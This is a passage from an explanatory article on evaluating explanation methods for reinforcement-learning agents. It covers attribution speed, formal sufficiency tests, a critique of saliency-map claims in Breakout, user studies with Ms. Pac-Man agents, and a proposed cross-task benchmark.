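The methods also differed in speed. In Lunar Lander, which has eight features, all seven took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation. In the basketball game, which has 520 features, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds and LIME took about 10. At those speeds, explaining 10,000 states would take 30 seconds with TabularSHAP and more than a day with LIME.

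Speed mattered in the one practical case Xiong and colleagues describe. Computer-controlled fighters in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint* were supposed to follow one attack with a special move, but attacked twice first. TabularSHAP's attributions for the extra attack pointed to a feature that marked the special move as unavailable. The engineers found a programming error that made the game treat fighters as off the ground after an attack. Once they fixed it, the fighters learned the correct sequence. This is good evidence that TabularSHAP can be useful, because its explanation led to a repair that worked. But it is a single success reported by the method's inventors, and it doesn't show how often TabularSHAP misleads engineers.

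### Do the top features guarantee the action?

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) uses a much stricter test. A set of features counts as an explanation only if fixing those features guarantees the agent's action, whatever values the others take. At (3, 2) on the three-by-three grid, the column alone is enough, because the robot goes down from every square in column 3 where it acts. At (2, 2), both features are needed.

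To explain several steps, the set of features must guarantee every action in the sequence, but the rules of the environment can reduce the number of features needed. If the robot's column and row are fixed at (2, 2), it must go right to (3, 2) and then down, so these two features explain both moves. Explaining each move separately would take three features, because it would add the column at the second step.

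Bassan and colleagues tested agents trained with PPO on two navigation tasks. The agent observes eight features in GridWorld and nine in TurtleBot, a simulation of a wheeled robot. A verification program found the smallest set of features that guaranteed the agent's actions. In GridWorld, these sets contained seven features on average, compared with 35 when the program explained each step separately. In one run of eight steps, five of the 64 feature values were enough to guarantee the actions.

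They then let LIME and SHAP choose the same number of features for each run, and checked whether those features also guaranteed the actions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which they did:

| Steps in the run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, LIME | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GridWorld, SHAP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurtleBot, LIME | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
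| TurtleBot, SHAP | 23 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIME and SHAP may have chosen some relevant features even where they scored zero, because they could choose only as many features as the smallest sufficient set contains, so a single wrong choice usually meant failure. The fall after the first step is also unsurprising. If steps are independent, a method that is right 15% of the time at one step will be right at both of two steps only about 2% of the time. The chance that a readable copy matches its teacher at every step also falls as the number of steps grows.

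The results for a single step are more informative. Every sufficient set in GridWorld had at least five of the eight features. If only one set of five were sufficient, choosing five features at random would find it 1.8% of the time (1 in 56), which is only slightly below SHAP's 2%.

LIME and SHAP are designed to estimate each feature's contribution, not to find sets of features that guarantee an action. The formal test requires this guarantee to hold even for combinations of values the agent may never encounter. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against interpreting the top features as enough to produce the agent's action, but not evidence that the attributions themselves are wrong.

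The formal test is also hard to apply to large agents. The GridWorld networks had only two layers of eight neurons, and the time needed to check a neural network can grow exponentially with its size. Even so, the fastest method for finding the smallest sets took 39 seconds on average and solved 99.7% of the GridWorld cases.

A looser test of sufficiency is to let an agent act on the chosen features alone. Saulières describes how Wäldchen and colleagues did this with Connect Four in 2022. An attribution method marked the important squares, the agent saw only those squares, and the researchers counted how often it won. The win rate reflects consequences over a whole game and isn't affected by mistakes that don't change the result. However, the test requires an agent that can play with part of the board hidden.

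### Testing a story about a saliency map

People often use an attribution to explain what the agent is trying to do. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had done this with saliency maps, and found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

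Some of the claims couldn't be tested. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show that it had not made this mistake. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim so that an experiment could refute it, by stating which objects are bright on the map, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and how that leads it to act.

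Researchers tested a well-known explanation of how agents play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often break a tunnel through the wall and hit the bricks at the top. The saliency map is bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the tunnel should move the bright region with it.

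Atrey and colleagues used a version of the game whose state they could edit, and reflected the wall, moving the tunnel to the other side. In a second test they also reflected the ball and paddle. The bright pattern didn't appear around the moved tunnel in either test, so the map was not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are.

Editing the game's state also avoids the impossible images that blurring or masking creates, since a reflected wall is still a normal Breakout screen. However, the test only compares one map with another. If the maps differ, the agent might still send the ball to the new tunnel, or it might have learned to use tunnels only on one side. Checking where the ball goes would show which is true.

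The same approach could test other kinds of explanation. If a tree, a graph or an attribution suggests that a car brakes because a pedestrian is near, a developer can move the pedestrian and see whether the car still brakes. This requires an editable simulator and tests one claim at a time.

### Tests with people

None of these tests measures whether an explanation helps anyone. *Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few user studies to compare several kinds of explanation of a whole policy. According to Saulières, participants saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips with saliency maps, graphs of the agent's behaviour, or graphs combined with saliency maps. Pierson's thesis on this research, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, reports that participants answered more questions about the agents and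 their strategies correctly with the alternatives than with existing summaries. Which explanation helped most depended on the context, and participants' trust in their own assessments didn't directly match how well they did.

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* tested whether people understand a policy better from a complete description or from a list of its differences from a policy they already know. Complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were no longer than the lists. A comparison between a graph and a set of clips should therefore also control for how much people have to take in from each.

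More recent work concentrates on what to ask participants. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers often ask people only whether they feel confident or find an explanation clear. They recommend measuring what people can do with it, and compare several tasks:

- **Predict the next action.** This is easy to mark, but people may guess correctly anyway, and one action reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of steps.
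- **Identify the agent's goal.** This covers long-term behaviour, but someone has to train several agents with different rewards.
- **Identify its next sub-goal.** This suits long tasks, but researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal.
- **Say what would change its action.** Running the policy on the altered state gives the answer.
- **Work alongside the agent.** The team's score shows whether the explanation helped, but a team may also do well without one.

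If an explanation states the agent's next action, asking people to predict that action doesn't test whether they understand the agent, because they can copy the answer from the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a control group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action. Without one, researchers can't tell how much people would have guessed from common sense.

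Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the second task in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eat dots, eat power pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose which of the four goals each agent had. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation.

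| Explanation | Goals identified | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so only the video was clearly useful for all four goals. The list of expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, whose goal people identified 50.5% of the time. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign alone.

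The saliency maps misled people, whose most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people think matter for a goal differ from the parts the networks use. This fits Huber's earlier finding that adding saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS clips didn't significantly improve people's answers.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to which ones had helped them. They rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although they did barely better than guessing with it. They found the expected rewards hardest to understand, yet did second best with them. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those were right. Confidence rose with accuracy for the video, so this mismatch doesn't occur with every explanation.

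The video had an advantage in this test because someone who sees Pac-Man chase ghosts can more or less see the goal. This is fair if the purpose is to recognise goals, but the result doesn't show that videos would help people find out which features an agent relies on. The study also tested only one algorithm on one game, and it had no group without an explanation, although the description of the next action nearly served as one.

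### Why a claim of generality is hard to check

Studies like these are uncommon. Saulières counts 238 works on explaining agents, most of which appeared by 2024. Only 55 (23%) included a user study, and 55 (23%) compared their explanations with those of another method for agents. Towers and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Milani and colleagues in which 16 of 74 papers (22%) included a user study, so user studies don't seem to have become much more common.

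Both practices are needed to show that one method helps people more than another, but Saulières doesn't report how many works did both. The number can't be more than 55, and it would be about 13 if the two practices were unrelated.

A method with good results in its own paper may not be general, because its inventors usually choose the task, the agent, the features and the questions. If one paper reports 80% correct answers about a driving agent and another reports 60% about a game, the first method may be better, or the driving questions may have been easier. Success with a DQN agent in one paper and a PPO agent in another also doesn't show that the same method works on both, because the method may have been changed between papers.

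None of the larger comparisons tests whether the same method helps people understand different agents in different tasks. XRL-Bench covers six games, but five of its six agents are DQN agents, and it doesn't test explanations on people. Bassan and colleagues used two tasks and one training algorithm. Towers and colleagues tested explanations on people, but with only one algorithm and one game.

### A test that would check it

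A suitable test would keep the method the same and change everything else. It could work like this:

1. **Fix the method in advance.** Its inventors hand over the program and its settings before they know the tasks. For each new task, the program receives only what comes with it, such as feature names and recordings. If a person has to add a vocabulary, the organisers record how many hours it takes.
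2. **Vary the agents and tasks.** The organisers choose four tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, driving, controlling traffic lights and playing Ms. Pac-Man. For each, they train one agent with DQN, one with PPO and one whose policy is a decision tree, which makes 12 agents.
3. **Give some agents odd habits.** People can often guess what a sensible agent will do. They are less likely to guess that a car brakes late only in the left lane.
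4. **Divide the participants into three groups.** One gets the explanation, one watches an unselected recording for the same length of time, and one gets neither.
5. **Ask about situations that nobody has seen.** Participants predict what the agent will do in new states, some of them rare and dangerous. The organisers then run the agent to get the answers.

Rachum and colleagues propose a definition of a behaviour that would help with the last step. It turns a habit into a number calculated from the policy, so organisers could ask how often the car changes lanes when another is close ahead, and mark the answers exactly.

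The results should include the gain for each of the 12 agents, not just the average. A method that adds 20 points for nine agents and nothing for three has an average gain of 15, the same as a method that adds 15 points for all of them, but only the second is general. If a method can't run on an agent, its gain there is zero. HIGHLIGHTS couldn't run on the PPO agents unless its program could estimate their Q-values. A tree made with DAgger could copy all three agents in a task with named features, but it would need an additional method to handle the pixels of Ms. Pac-Man.

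Such a test would be large but affordable. With 30 people in each group for each agent, it would need 1,080 participants. If each answered 20 questions, every group would give 600 answers, and the random error in its score would be about 2 percentage points if those answers were independent. The actual error would be somewhat larger because answers from the same person are correlated, but a gain of 10 points should still be detectable. Towers and colleagues paid each participant £5 for a survey that typically took 14 minutes. At that rate, paying the participants would cost £5,400.

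People can predict an agent's actions correctly without knowing its reasons. Some questions should therefore use altered states, such as a road sign whose arrow and distance conflict. Atrey and colleagues also used altered states. The right participants depend on the task. Almost anyone can learn to predict Pac-Man in a few minutes, but the organisers would need some traffic engineers for the traffic lights.

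The same experiment could measure how instability in an explanation method affects users. Half of each explanation group would see the output of one run of the method, and the other half would see the output of a second run with different random samples. If the two halves made different predictions about the same agent, the explanation would be too unstable to rely on, even if the two outputs looked similar.
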